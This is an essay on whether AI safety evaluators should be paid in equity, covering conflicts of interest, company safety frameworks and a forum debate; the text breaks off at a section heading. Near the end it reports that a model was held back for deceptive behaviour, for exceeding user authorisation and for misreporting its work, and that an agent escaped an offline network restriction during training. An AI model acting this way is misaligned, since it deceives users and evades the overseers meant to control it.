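# Should AI safety researchers hold equity in the companies whose models they assess?

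## Who judges risk at an AI company and how they are paid

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, employ people to test whether a new model could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A risk evaluator is a person whose findings bear on whether the company trains the model further, releases it or holds it back. Most risk evaluators, like most of their colleagues, receive part of their pay as equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to receive or buy them.

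Suppose a company plans to release its next AI model in two weeks, and an evaluator's tests suggest that the model could guide someone with an ordinary science degree through much of the work of making a biological weapon. Some of the runs failed, and a colleague thinks the questions stuck too close to textbook material. If she recommends a delay and the company's leaders agree, a competitor may get to market first and the company's share price may fall. The company has paid her partly in shares, and they make up a good part of her savings. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether it should have paid her that way.

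### What a conflict of interest is

The evaluator has a conflict of interest. The term's technical sense is narrower than its everyday one, which is often an accusation. In 1993 Dennis Thompson, a political theorist writing for doctors, distinguished a professional's primary interest, which is whatever the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research, from secondary interests. Money is the usual secondary interest, though reputation and loyalty to friends count too. Thompson saw nothing improper in wanting money, only in letting it influence a professional decision more than it should. Because outsiders can rarely observe that influence, he wanted rules based on circumstances rather than motives. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, an American body that advised on health policy, built on his account and defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create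 a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action concerning a primary one.

A risk evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of the danger, and her secondary interest is the value of her shares. Under the 2009 definition, she has a conflict from the day she acquires the shares, even if she later recommends a delay and loses money by it. Having a conflict therefore does not imply that she has done anything wrong.

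Conflicts of interest differ in severity. Thompson and the Institute both asked how much the secondary interest is worth and how much discretion the person has. Someone who must decide whether a few ambiguous test runs indicate a danger has much more room to skew the result than someone who reads a number off a scale.

### How equity pay works

An equity grant is a company's promise to give an employee stock, typically made on hiring and often again in later years. The stock vests, or becomes hers, in instalments, commonly over about four years, and if she leaves early she normally forfeits whatever has not vested. Her stake, meaning what she could gain or lose when the company's value changes, therefore includes unvested shares.

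Equity grants take two main forms, options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share, at no charge, once certain conditions are met. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had options outstanding at an average exercise price of $2.89 in June 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which drew on the company's registration statement. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it sold shares to the public at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the holder of an average option could pay $2.89 for a share worth $83, a gain of $80.11 before tax.

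Restricted stock units and options lose value at different rates when the share price falls. If an $83 share loses half its value, so does a restricted stock unit. An option with an exercise price of $2.89 loses slightly more than half of its gain, but an option that a recent hire received at, say, $70 would give her no gain if she had to exercise it at the new price. Two evaluators on the same team whose holdings look equal can therefore face quite different losses from the same halted release.

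Vesting also affects an evaluator's incentives. At the end of June, just over half of the paper gain on Anthropic's options came from options that employees could already exercise, according to figures reported by International Business Times UK. The rest came from options that still depended on conditions. If an evaluator with unvested equity reports an unwelcome finding, the share price could fall, and she could also lose her job before the shares vest.

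Employees of a private company can't sell their shares on an open market. Some companies arrange a tender offer, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares from existing holders at a set price. Anthropic completed one in April 2026 that covered about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, roughly $4.66 billion in all, and let selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sell some of their stock. The listing price seven months later was more than three times as high, so an evaluator who had sold in April to ease her conscience would have missed a large gain.

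A listing creates a market for a company's shares, but insiders usually cannot sell freely at first. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a lock-up as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing, which keeps insiders from selling too much stock at once. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. International Business Times UK reported that eligible staff and directors could transfer up to 10% of the securities it covers from the first trading day and a further 35% after the company publishes its annual results for 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* ties the second stage to the first quarterly results instead, but the prospectus schedule reported by Financial Express also shows a large release after the annual results. The seven co-founders must keep most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls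 up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

After those two stages, most Anthropic employees may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint reported that US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and that Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many of its staff. The plans reduce the risk of insider trading, and they rightly prevent a risk evaluator from selling as soon as she learns that a model is dangerous. But they also prevent her from selling her stake quickly when she is about to write a report that might lower its value. Until a planned sale goes through, her wealth depends on the value of the company whose model she is judging.

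Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented because the company had to describe them to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. In *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, Compton (2026) put the combined holding of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shares have traded publicly for two decades, so its staff do not have to wait for a listing or for a lock-up to expire.

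### From a test result to a decision

Each of these companies has published a safety framework that lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and sets out what the company will do when a model is close to having them. The frameworks also show the steps between an evaluator's finding and any action on it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models the company has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. A new model does not automatically require a new report, but the company must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The company's own subject experts assess the risks and write the draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders then criticise. The draft and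 the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to govern the company, receive the decision and the papers behind it only afterwards.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if a major reason for going ahead is Anthropic's argument that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose.

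The policy leaves much to the experts' judgment. A Risk Report must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which can't be determined from test scores alone. The evaluator with the messy biology results would be providing evidence for that judgment, and her choice of words could matter as much as her numbers. Other staff have a chance to disagree, since at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and anyone on the staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

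When Anthropic brings in external reviewers for a Risk Report, neither the reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation's reporting chain may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The procedure for the internal draft does not require this of the experts who write it.

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may approve a release or ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework does not identify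 the group's members, as the article *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders cannot look up what the members own.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. An upcoming model, Astra, had come close to the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* adds that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. These pauses suggest that findings about risk can stop expensive work.

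It is harder to say who now produces such findings at OpenAI. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical side of the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Eight months later, an entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and given the work to other groups. The entry was machine-written, so it deserves some caution. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life, with the board committee still overseeing the results. It says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, so it is unclear whether the group reviews all of them.

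Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it could contribute to severe harm without further protection. If a model reaches that level, the company adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It must also have a safety case, a written argument that this risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" accepts or rejects the safety case before any public release. The framework does not specify who sits on that body. A progress report by Google (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, which may be the same body or overlap with it.

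A commentary on the new version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the framework has a thin section on governance and still relies on internal judgement. Google partly concedes this, writing in the framework that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Under the framework, if the risk is that outsiders will misuse a model, Google must show adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it externally, but may continue developing it without them if it protects the model well enough against theft.

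### Who counts as a risk evaluator

A 2024 proposal called for AI companies to pay their risk evaluators in cash, and one of the first things readers asked was whom it covered. People arguing about equity often switch between "safety staff", "the people who decide" and "everyone at the company", though these groups have different powers over a release.

Testers design and run the evaluations. They rarely decide anything, but they have more discretion than their role suggests. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave up too early on drawing it out. Google's framework warns that outsiders may try much harder to draw out a dangerous ability than the company does when it assesses the risk, so it asks for conservative tests. An evaluator with money at stake has to judge how many more days to spend trying.

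People who write risk reports, and advisers such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, use test results to issue either a halt recommendation, which is a finding that training or release should stop or wait, or an all-clear. In a small team, the same person may do the testing and the writing. This report counts both the testers and the people who interpret their results as risk evaluators. The conflict of interest is probably sharpest for the report writers, because they do the most interpreting.

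Many other safety researchers have no formal say in any release. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described his new job as helping to design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Such work may make a model safer without producing a finding that a release depends on. The distinction is unclear at Anthropic, because the company asks for internal comments on its Risk Reports and a researcher's objection could change one. Still, taking equity away from everyone who works on safety would be a much larger step than taking it from the few dozen or few hundred people who test models and write the reports.

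Executives receive the findings and decide how to respond. They also hold shares, and no framework described above requires them to give up those shares before deciding. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer together give final approval to Risk Reports. According to thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders, including Amodei, will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

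## The case for paying risk evaluators in cash

In September 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk on the online forum LessWrong, proposed in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that AI companies stop paying their risk evaluators in equity. Scholl suspects that it will be hard to make powerful AI systems reliably do what people intend, but he argues that even if it turns out to be easy, companies still have to get the basics right. He thinks they are failing at one of the simplest, because nearly everyone whose job is to raise the alarm could lose a great deal of money by doing so.

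Scholl raised the matter again in November 2025, when Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity, and said that anyone accepting such a job should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if their own evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but said he would accept the equity for now.

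### The premises

Scholl's post and the discussions around it contain an argument with five premises:

1. Risk evaluators hold large stakes in the companies that employ them.
2. A halt in training or deployment would probably lower the value of those stakes.
3. Evidence that a model is dangerous will usually be ambiguous.
4. When evidence is ambiguous, even honourable people tend to rationalise, which means reaching the conclusion they prefer while sincerely believing that the evidence led there.
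5. Paying evaluators in cash would remove this pressure cheaply.

All five are empirical claims, although what counts as cheap also depends on how much one thinks an unbiased finding is worth.

Scholl judged the size of the equity stakes from what he had heard and from job listings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Better figures now exist for Anthropic, where employees together hold $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. Early employees raise that average, and a tester who joined last year may own far less. But even a twentieth of the average would be a large sum to most people.

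Scholl was right to say only that a halt seemed likely to lower the value of the shares, because a two-week delay may cost shareholders little. A company whose model caused a disaster could lose much more than one that waited, so shareholders have some reason to want careful testing. But they have less reason than the public does. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while other people could lose their lives, and shareholders collect much of the gain if a risky release goes well.

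Scholl had discussed ambiguity in an earlier comment on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He wrote that nobody understands the models well enough to check directly for the most worrying properties, so testers look for proxies. For example, they might test whether a model can search a computer's files for passwords, a skill it might need before it could copy itself to other machines without help. Passing the test does not show that the model can copy itself. Scholl concluded that detecting a threat and deciding how to respond both rested on "wildly subjective judgment calls". Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the current version still leaves much to its experts' judgement.

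Some dangers are easier to test for than others. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during an evaluation, testers know it can. But they can't let a novice build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's advice works, so they have to infer the answer from safer tasks.

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes rationalisation as favouring a conclusion because of something that has little bearing on whether it is true, such as self-interest, which then biases how a person looks for reasons and weighs them. The evaluator with the messy biology results could rationalise without falsifying anything, and could defend her choices to a reviewer and to herself. For example, she might repeat the alarming runs but not the reassuring ones, or accept her colleague's objection about textbook material without checking it.

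People who rationalise believe their own reasons, so they can't reliably tell whether they are doing it. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, Drake Thomas, who has worked on training models at Anthropic, said he didn't notice his equity weighing on him when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is weak evidence that it has no effect. Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect his equity influenced him, but he remained confident that the effect was tiny. Experiments on people with financial stakes can provide better evidence of this influence than people's accounts of their own motives.

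The weakest premise in the case for cash is that it would remove the pressure on evaluators. A cash salary still comes from the company, and, as Carlsmith pointed out, someone who fears losing it may also avoid causing trouble. An evaluator who switched to cash would keep the shares she had already earned unless she sold them, and her friends at work would still want the release to go ahead.

Supporters can still make the more modest claim that cash removes one source of pressure and that a company can switch to it by rewriting a few contracts. One commenter in the same discussion granted that having friends and colleagues who all believe in something might distort judgement more than equity does, but concluded that safety staff should refuse equity and also plan how to resist the social pressure. That seems right, since having one bias doesn't justify keeping another. But if social pressure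 alone would be enough to make evaluators call a model safe, paying them in cash would change few decisions.

### Why the argument depends on ambiguity

People often respond to the proposal by saying that nobody would trade the world for money. One commenter on Carlsmith's post thought something had gone badly wrong if a person cared more about money than human survival, and wondered whether anyone equity could sway was right for the job.

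The reply in the thread was that an evaluator will rarely face a clear choice between her shares and human survival. People measure AI risk so poorly that it probably won't be obvious in any given case that survival is at stake. Almost any evaluator would give up her shares to prevent a catastrophe she could plainly see coming. Supporters of cash pay are worried about the evaluator who looks at mixed results and honestly can't tell whether the model is dangerous.

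Suppose a company's rule is to hold back a model if there is more than a 5% chance that it could help someone cause mass deaths. If the evidence is strong, competent evaluators might put the chance between 40% and 60%, and a preference that shifts an estimate by two points wouldn't change the decision. If the evidence is poor, reasonable estimates might run from 2% to 10%, and the same shift could move an evaluator from 6% to 4%, and so from recommending a halt to recommending release. Nobody could accuse her of dishonesty, because both estimates are defensible.

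The reply also questioned whether any given action would help. An evaluator who expects a competitor to release a similar model within months can tell herself, perhaps correctly, that delaying the model she is assessing would protect nobody. Anthropic's policy allows for this kind of argument, subject to extra approval. But if her savings depend on the release, she has a reason to find the argument convincing before she has examined it.

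If this account is correct, hiring people of good character helps less than one might hope, because character mostly protects against temptations people can recognise. The case for cash would also be strongest where tests are poor, and would weaken if testers learned to measure the dangers directly.

### How many people should it cover?

In his post, Scholl mentions "nearly all AI company staff" when describing the problem, but he proposes cash pay only for risk evaluators. When a reader asked whether the two groups were the same, he said the evaluators were a much smaller group. He wasn't sure who had the most influence over risk evaluation, but he named safety staff, red-teamers (people who probe a model for dangerous behaviour) and company leadership as the most obvious examples. Leaders mostly receive findings rather than produce them, so including them extends the proposal to people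 who decide on releases as well as those who judge risks.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also said in 2011 guidance that banks should keep risk managers' incentives independent of the business lines they monitor, according to slides published by its regional bank in Atlanta.

Another commenter on Scholl's post went much further, and would have felt more comfortable if no technical, policy or strategy staff held ordinary equity, including those who work on making models more capable. More people would then be free to notice a problem, which would remove one distortion from the company's thinking. The commenter admitted that this might be too expensive, and a rough estimate in the same discussion was $600 million a year in extra cash for a thousand mid-level staff. The same commenter also suggested a cheaper option, "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to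 be safe and hugely beneficial. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and the holders would have a financial stake in the decision.

A practical advantage of the wider version is that the company wouldn't have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Carlsmith's job shows how hard that can be. His work on Claude's constitution isn't a formal condition of any release, yet Scholl treated it as a kind of evaluation. Another participant cared more about Carlsmith refusing equity than about Thomas refusing it, because they thought Carlsmith's visible impartiality was more likely to matter one day. On that view, a person's likely influence matters, regardless of their job title.

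Still, the premises about ambiguity and rationalisation apply most directly to people who must turn uncertain results into a finding. A software engineer who builds billing systems may want the company to prosper, but nobody relies on her for an impartial account of biological risk. The narrow version therefore gets most of the benefit for much less money. Evaluators would have to be paid as much in cash as their colleagues receive in cash and equity together. Otherwise, as Carlsmith noted, safety work would become less attractive than work on making models more capable.

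#### Shares in other companies

An evaluator paid in cash could still own shares in chip makers, cloud providers or rival AI companies. Scholl thought that people with influence over risk assessment would ideally sell these too, but he acknowledged that this is difficult because AI companies are so entangled with the rest of the stock market. He put the employer's own shares first because staff influence their own company's value much more than any other company's. Carlsmith, who already held various AI-related stocks, made much the same point in a footnote to his announcement.

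Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million of her employer's shares and $1 million of a chip maker's. Her report delays a major release, and the employer's share price then falls by 10% and the chip maker's by 0.5%. She loses $100,000 on the first holding and $5,000 on the second. If she owned shares in a rival instead, she might gain from the delay, which would bias her towards recommending it.

Scholl's ranking is less secure if a finding could lead to an industry-wide pause, because AI-related shares would then probably fall together. He had raised that possibility in April 2024 with Holden Karnofsky, who had just left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, for a think tank. Karnofsky (2024) disclosed in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was married to the president of a major AI company (Daniela Amodei of Anthropic). Scholl guessed that Karnofsky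 might be among the ten people who would lose the most money in an AI pause, and asked whether he was trying to convert the equity into cash.

Karnofsky replied that his wife had no plans to sell all of her equity. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important voting rights, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, with or without the equity. He added that the policies he advocated would, if anything, probably reduce its value. Scholl's question applied the argument for cash pay to a spouse's holdings and to a person who worked for no AI company. Karnofsky's answer shows that some conflicts of interest would remain however a company paid its staff.

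### Is refusing a sign of bad faith?

A commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argued that the reform looks easy unless a company has incentives it claims not to have. Seeing whether companies adopt it should therefore make their incentives clearer, especially if everyone knows that they could. This test applies to Anthropic because it already bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but not the staff who draft them, from having a financial interest in the company.

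A company's refusal to pay evaluators in cash is informative only if a company that took safety seriously would probably have agreed. There are innocent reasons to refuse. A young company may be short of cash, although that excuse is weak for one that can raise billions and would be changing pay for only a few dozen or a few hundred people. Staff also move between teams, and an engineer might turn down a temporary evaluation role if it meant giving up future grants of equity.

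Pay parity is a more serious difficulty. An evaluator paid the cash value of an Anthropic share at the April tender offer would have received less than a third of what a colleague's share was worth at the November listing. The company could have offered her more, but it couldn't have known how much more would be enough, and good candidates might have refused the job. Or its leaders may believe, as Thomas does about himself, that equity has little effect on the judgement of the people they hire. That belief could be sincere even if it is wrong.

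Adopting cash pay would not prove much, because a company could pay its evaluators in cash and then ignore them. A fairer test would be whether the company offers evaluators cash of similar value to their equity, or explains why it does not. If the choice is voluntary, the people who care most about money would be the most likely to keep their shares. But the offer would let evaluators give up their equity and keep their jobs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before his equity would have vested, could say that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation, but by then he no longer worked there.

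## The case for letting safety staff hold equity

Carlsmith has defended taking equity while granting much of the case against it. In his November 2025 reply to Scholl, he agreed that employees who influence how an AI company trades safety against commercial success lose money when they decide in favour of safety, and could lose a great deal over a decision as large as dropping out of the AI race. He thought money could distort what people believe, for instance about the results of a safety test, and could also lead someone who fully understood the risk to do what was best for a shareholder rather than for the world. He wrote that refusing equity would go far towards removing both dangers.

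He accepted the equity anyway, because there was too much money at stake to "turn it down casually". He could give a lot of it away. It would also give him security, let him change careers or fund his own projects, and help his family. He openly weighed these personal reasons alongside the charitable ones.

Carlsmith called this his best guess for now. He might sell the shares or give them up if his influence at Anthropic changed or he came to see the costs differently. He also planned to live in a way that would leave him comfortable if he quit or the shares lost value. That should help, because an evaluator who has borrowed against her shares to buy a house has more to fear from a halt than one who lives on her salary. His plan to reconsider is less reassuring. If his influence grows, his stake will probably have grown too, and he will have to judge how badly the shares affect him while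 he still owns them.

### Giving the money away

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Carlsmith guessed that many people close to it should be glad that some Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, had not refused their equity, though he said this depended on how much they donated and to what. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity and expects to donate most of the rest. Dario Amodei has repeatedly pledged to give away 80% of his wealth, according to Axios.

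Anthropic also matches employees' donations of equity. Thomas said that the company gives $3 for every $1 from relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and $1 for every $1 from later employees, on up to a quarter. *akrolsmir's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted the less generous offer from the company's careers page.

Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half of them. Charities would get $5 million from her and $15 million from the company. If she had taken cash, she could still have given $5 million, but the company's $15 million would have depended on whether it matched cash gifts. A later employee with the same holding could pledge $2.5 million, and the company would add another $2.5 million. The donation argument is therefore much weaker for recent hires than for early employees.

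But donors still want the share price to rise. If the company matches in shares and the price falls by 10%, the early employee loses $500,000 of her own money instead of $1 million, but her charities lose $2 million. The more she cares about those charities, the more reason the pledge gives her to avoid a halt. She may also find this kind of bias harder to resist, because protecting money that could save lives feels like a good deed, while many people would be ashamed to call a model safe to protect their own fortune.

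Thomas accepts that pledged donations are a source of bias but thinks his own shares add very little to it. Other employees with similar views on charity own far more than he does, so even if he owned nothing, he would have 99% of the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If he is right, paying him in cash would not make him much more impartial. But evaluators who support the same causes as their colleagues would then have a larger conflict of interest than their own holdings would create, and some of those causes may be safety organisations that themselves judge AI companies.

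Another Anthropic employee tried to deal with the problem before joining. They began a written list of things that would make them quit, and resolved that neither their pay nor their pledged donations would count as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Some of the conditions were definite events, such as the company abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. Others, such as a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, depended on the employee's best judgement at the time. A critic asked what could ever count as such a violation if the company was predictably going to change the policy once it became too burdensome. Such resolutions probably work best when they name an unmistakable event. They offer less protection against gradual changes that each look reasonable to someone who would rather stay.

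### Friends, status and the office

Thomas thinks that other pressures distort his judgement far more than equity does, including the people around him, his stable and prestigious job, his reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings or accidentally say something wrong, and the appeal of having inside knowledge. He guesses that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco influences how a person thinks about AI risk at least ten times as much as equity does. The marriage that Karnofsky disclosed is an extreme example of a personal tie that would remain even if the shares were gone.

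Such pressures can do harm even if nobody lies. In another discussion, Thomas worried that well-meaning leaders at Anthropic might report things selectively, in self-serving ways that don't feel like deception and are easy to slip into under social pressure. This worried him more than a plot to deceive staff, which he called extremely implausible. Supporters of cash pay make much the same argument about money.

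Even if Thomas's guess is right, a small bias can matter when it pushes in the same direction as a large one. In the earlier example, the company has a 5% limit on the chance of mass deaths, and the evaluator would put the chance at 8% if nothing influenced her. Suppose wanting to get on with her colleagues lowers her estimate by 2.8 points, to 5.2%, so she still recommends a halt. If equity has a tenth of that effect, it lowers the estimate by another 0.28 points, to 4.92%, and she recommends release. Such close calls would be rare, though, so if equity really is that much weaker than friendship and status, replacing it with cash would change only a few findings.

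The two pressures are also hard to separate. The evaluator's colleagues own shares, so some of their impatience with a delay may come from their own stakes. If the company paid only her in cash, she would still work with people who stood to lose money because of her report. The social argument therefore supports broader measures, such as paying more of the staff in cash or having evaluators work somewhere else, but it doesn't justify letting her keep her shares.

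Thomas offered one piece of evidence about himself that doesn't rely on introspection. He said that if the value of his equity steered his actions much, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes. This suggests that he isn't greedy. But someone who neglects his taxes could still lean towards a convenient reading of a test, because that takes no effort, while reducing taxes takes hours of dull work. As of October 2024, Thomas was working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His experience of arguing for costly measures is relevant, but he was not describing what it is like to write the finding on which a release depends.

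### What refusing would cost safety work

A commenter on Scholl's 2024 post estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. By that estimate, a safety researcher on $850,000 who refused the equity and got nothing in its place would earn about $283,000. She could triple her income by moving to a team that makes models more capable.

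Carlsmith was unsure what the general rule should be, and he kept that apart from the question of what he should do himself. He distinguished four possible policies:

1. AI companies pay all their employees in cash, so that nobody holds equity.
2. Companies pay safety staff in cash, but as much overall as their colleagues receive.
3. Companies pay safety staff substantially less than other employees.
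4. Companies change nothing, but people expect safety staff to give up their equity voluntarily.

He thought that many strong AI researchers care somewhat about safety and a lot about money, and that this group will grow as the risks become more prominent. A large pay gap would drive some of them into other work. The remaining evaluators might be less biased, but there would be fewer of them and they might be less skilled. A team that misses a dangerous ability because nobody knew how to test for it could do as much harm as one that finds it and plays it down.

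This is a good argument against paying safety staff less or pressing them to refuse equity while their colleagues keep it. Carlsmith pointed out that people could press all employees to refuse equity, which would narrow the pay gap between safety work and other jobs, but staff at few companies are likely to agree. Replacing safety staff's equity with cash of equal value would avoid the gap, although the company would have to guess what the shares will be worth. Paying everyone in cash would avoid a gap within the company, but some staff might leave for competitors that still offered shares.

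An individual applicant usually can't choose among these policies. Axios reported that Anthropic does not negotiate over pay, so a new evaluator probably couldn't swap her shares for an equal amount of cash. She would have to accept the shares or take a large pay cut. Someone could reasonably accept the shares and still think the company should have offered cash. Carlsmith's decision to take the shares is therefore weak evidence about which policy is best, and he didn't present it as stronger evidence.

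### Hiring people who would give the money up

A company might instead try to hire evaluators whom money doesn't sway. One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* thought there would be a pretty good case for equity if all evaluators were incorruptible altruists, partly because losing money over a warning could later make it more credible. But the commenter still favoured cash, given what they knew of the actual companies.

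Anthropic does seem to screen applicants for willingness to put safety ahead of the value of their equity. Axios reported in August 2026 that all candidates have a culture interview, and that one applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A former employee said that interviewers work from suggested questions without a full script, which may be why some applicants remembered a question about a stock crash and others a more general one about safety and revenue. A person on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, said they had answered that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

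The interview question might put off people who care only about getting rich, and new employees learn from it that the company could one day stop. But applicants want the job, so they have a reason to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. A coach can now prepare them for this question too.

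Even a sincere answer wouldn't settle much, because the candidate imagines a company that has already recognised the danger and decided to stop, whereas an evaluator has to recognise the danger first.

The question may also have come too late to screen early employees, who tend to own the most shares. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the hiring process, though posts on Blind suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said that the company has held culture interviews since its first day, but the early ones may not have included this question. Dario Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If so, he does not think that screening has solved the problem.

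There is some evidence that Anthropic hires people who will give up money. Thomas has described the company as peppered with the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest. Jacob Coxon gave up money by leaving before his shares vested, although Axios reported that he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

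Coxon's departure also points to a weakness in relying on character. When people like him leave, the company loses some of the employees whom equity influences least. Those who stay are probably more attached, on average, to their jobs and shares, though some may stay because they disagree with him about the risks.

### Models that companies held back in 2026

In 2026, companies that pay staff in shares held models back for safety reasons several times, so equity does not reliably keep staff from stopping a model.

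In late September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI held the model back even though it had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on a difficult task.

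A few days earlier, OpenAI had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more precautions in place. It did this after an AI agent that was supposed to be working offline got round a network restriction during training on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff ended the training run about two and a half hours later.

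Anthropic limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber abilities, because of safety concerns. Axios noted that it is unclear whether the restriction cost the company revenue overall. Caution can also attract customers. After Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, its Claude app reached first place in the US app store charts.

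The halts that did happen are some evidence against the case for cash pay, since its supporters would surely have cited a year without any halts as evidence for it. Equity does not stop staff from reporting serious problems, or leaders from acting on them.

But these cases were easier to judge than the ones that most worry supporters, where the evidence is ambiguous, such as a few mixed results on biological weapons. Testers can compare a model's account of its work with a record of what it did, and an agent that reaches the internet from a supposedly offline system has plainly broken through a restriction. Shareholders also had commercial reasons to welcome the Astra decision, since businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. And OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital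 Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so it may recover much of what it spent.

Carlsmith was considering a far more expensive halt, in which Anthropic would drop out of the race on its own. He thought a time might come when it should, and he wished he were more confident that it would despite the commercial momentum against it. He was also wary of relying on the company to do good things at crippling cost to its business. Postponing one release is little evidence of how evaluators or executives would behave if the company's whole value were at risk.

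Another limitation of counting halts is that nobody outside the company can see the ones evaluators considered but decided not to recommend. Suppose a company's evaluators assess twenty models in a year, and impartial judges would have stopped five. If the evaluators talk themselves out of stopping two of those, the public sees three halts and may think well of the company for its caution. The public would see the same number if impartial judges would have stopped only three. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to give the same test results to competent people who own no shares and compare their conclusions, including on the models the company released.

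## How much an evaluator could lose if a model is halted

An evaluator's expected loss from a halt depends on the size of her stake, how far a halt would lower the share price, and how much her finding changes the chance of a halt. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 made it possible to estimate its employees' stakes fairly well. The effect of a halt on the share price is much less certain.

### What employees hold

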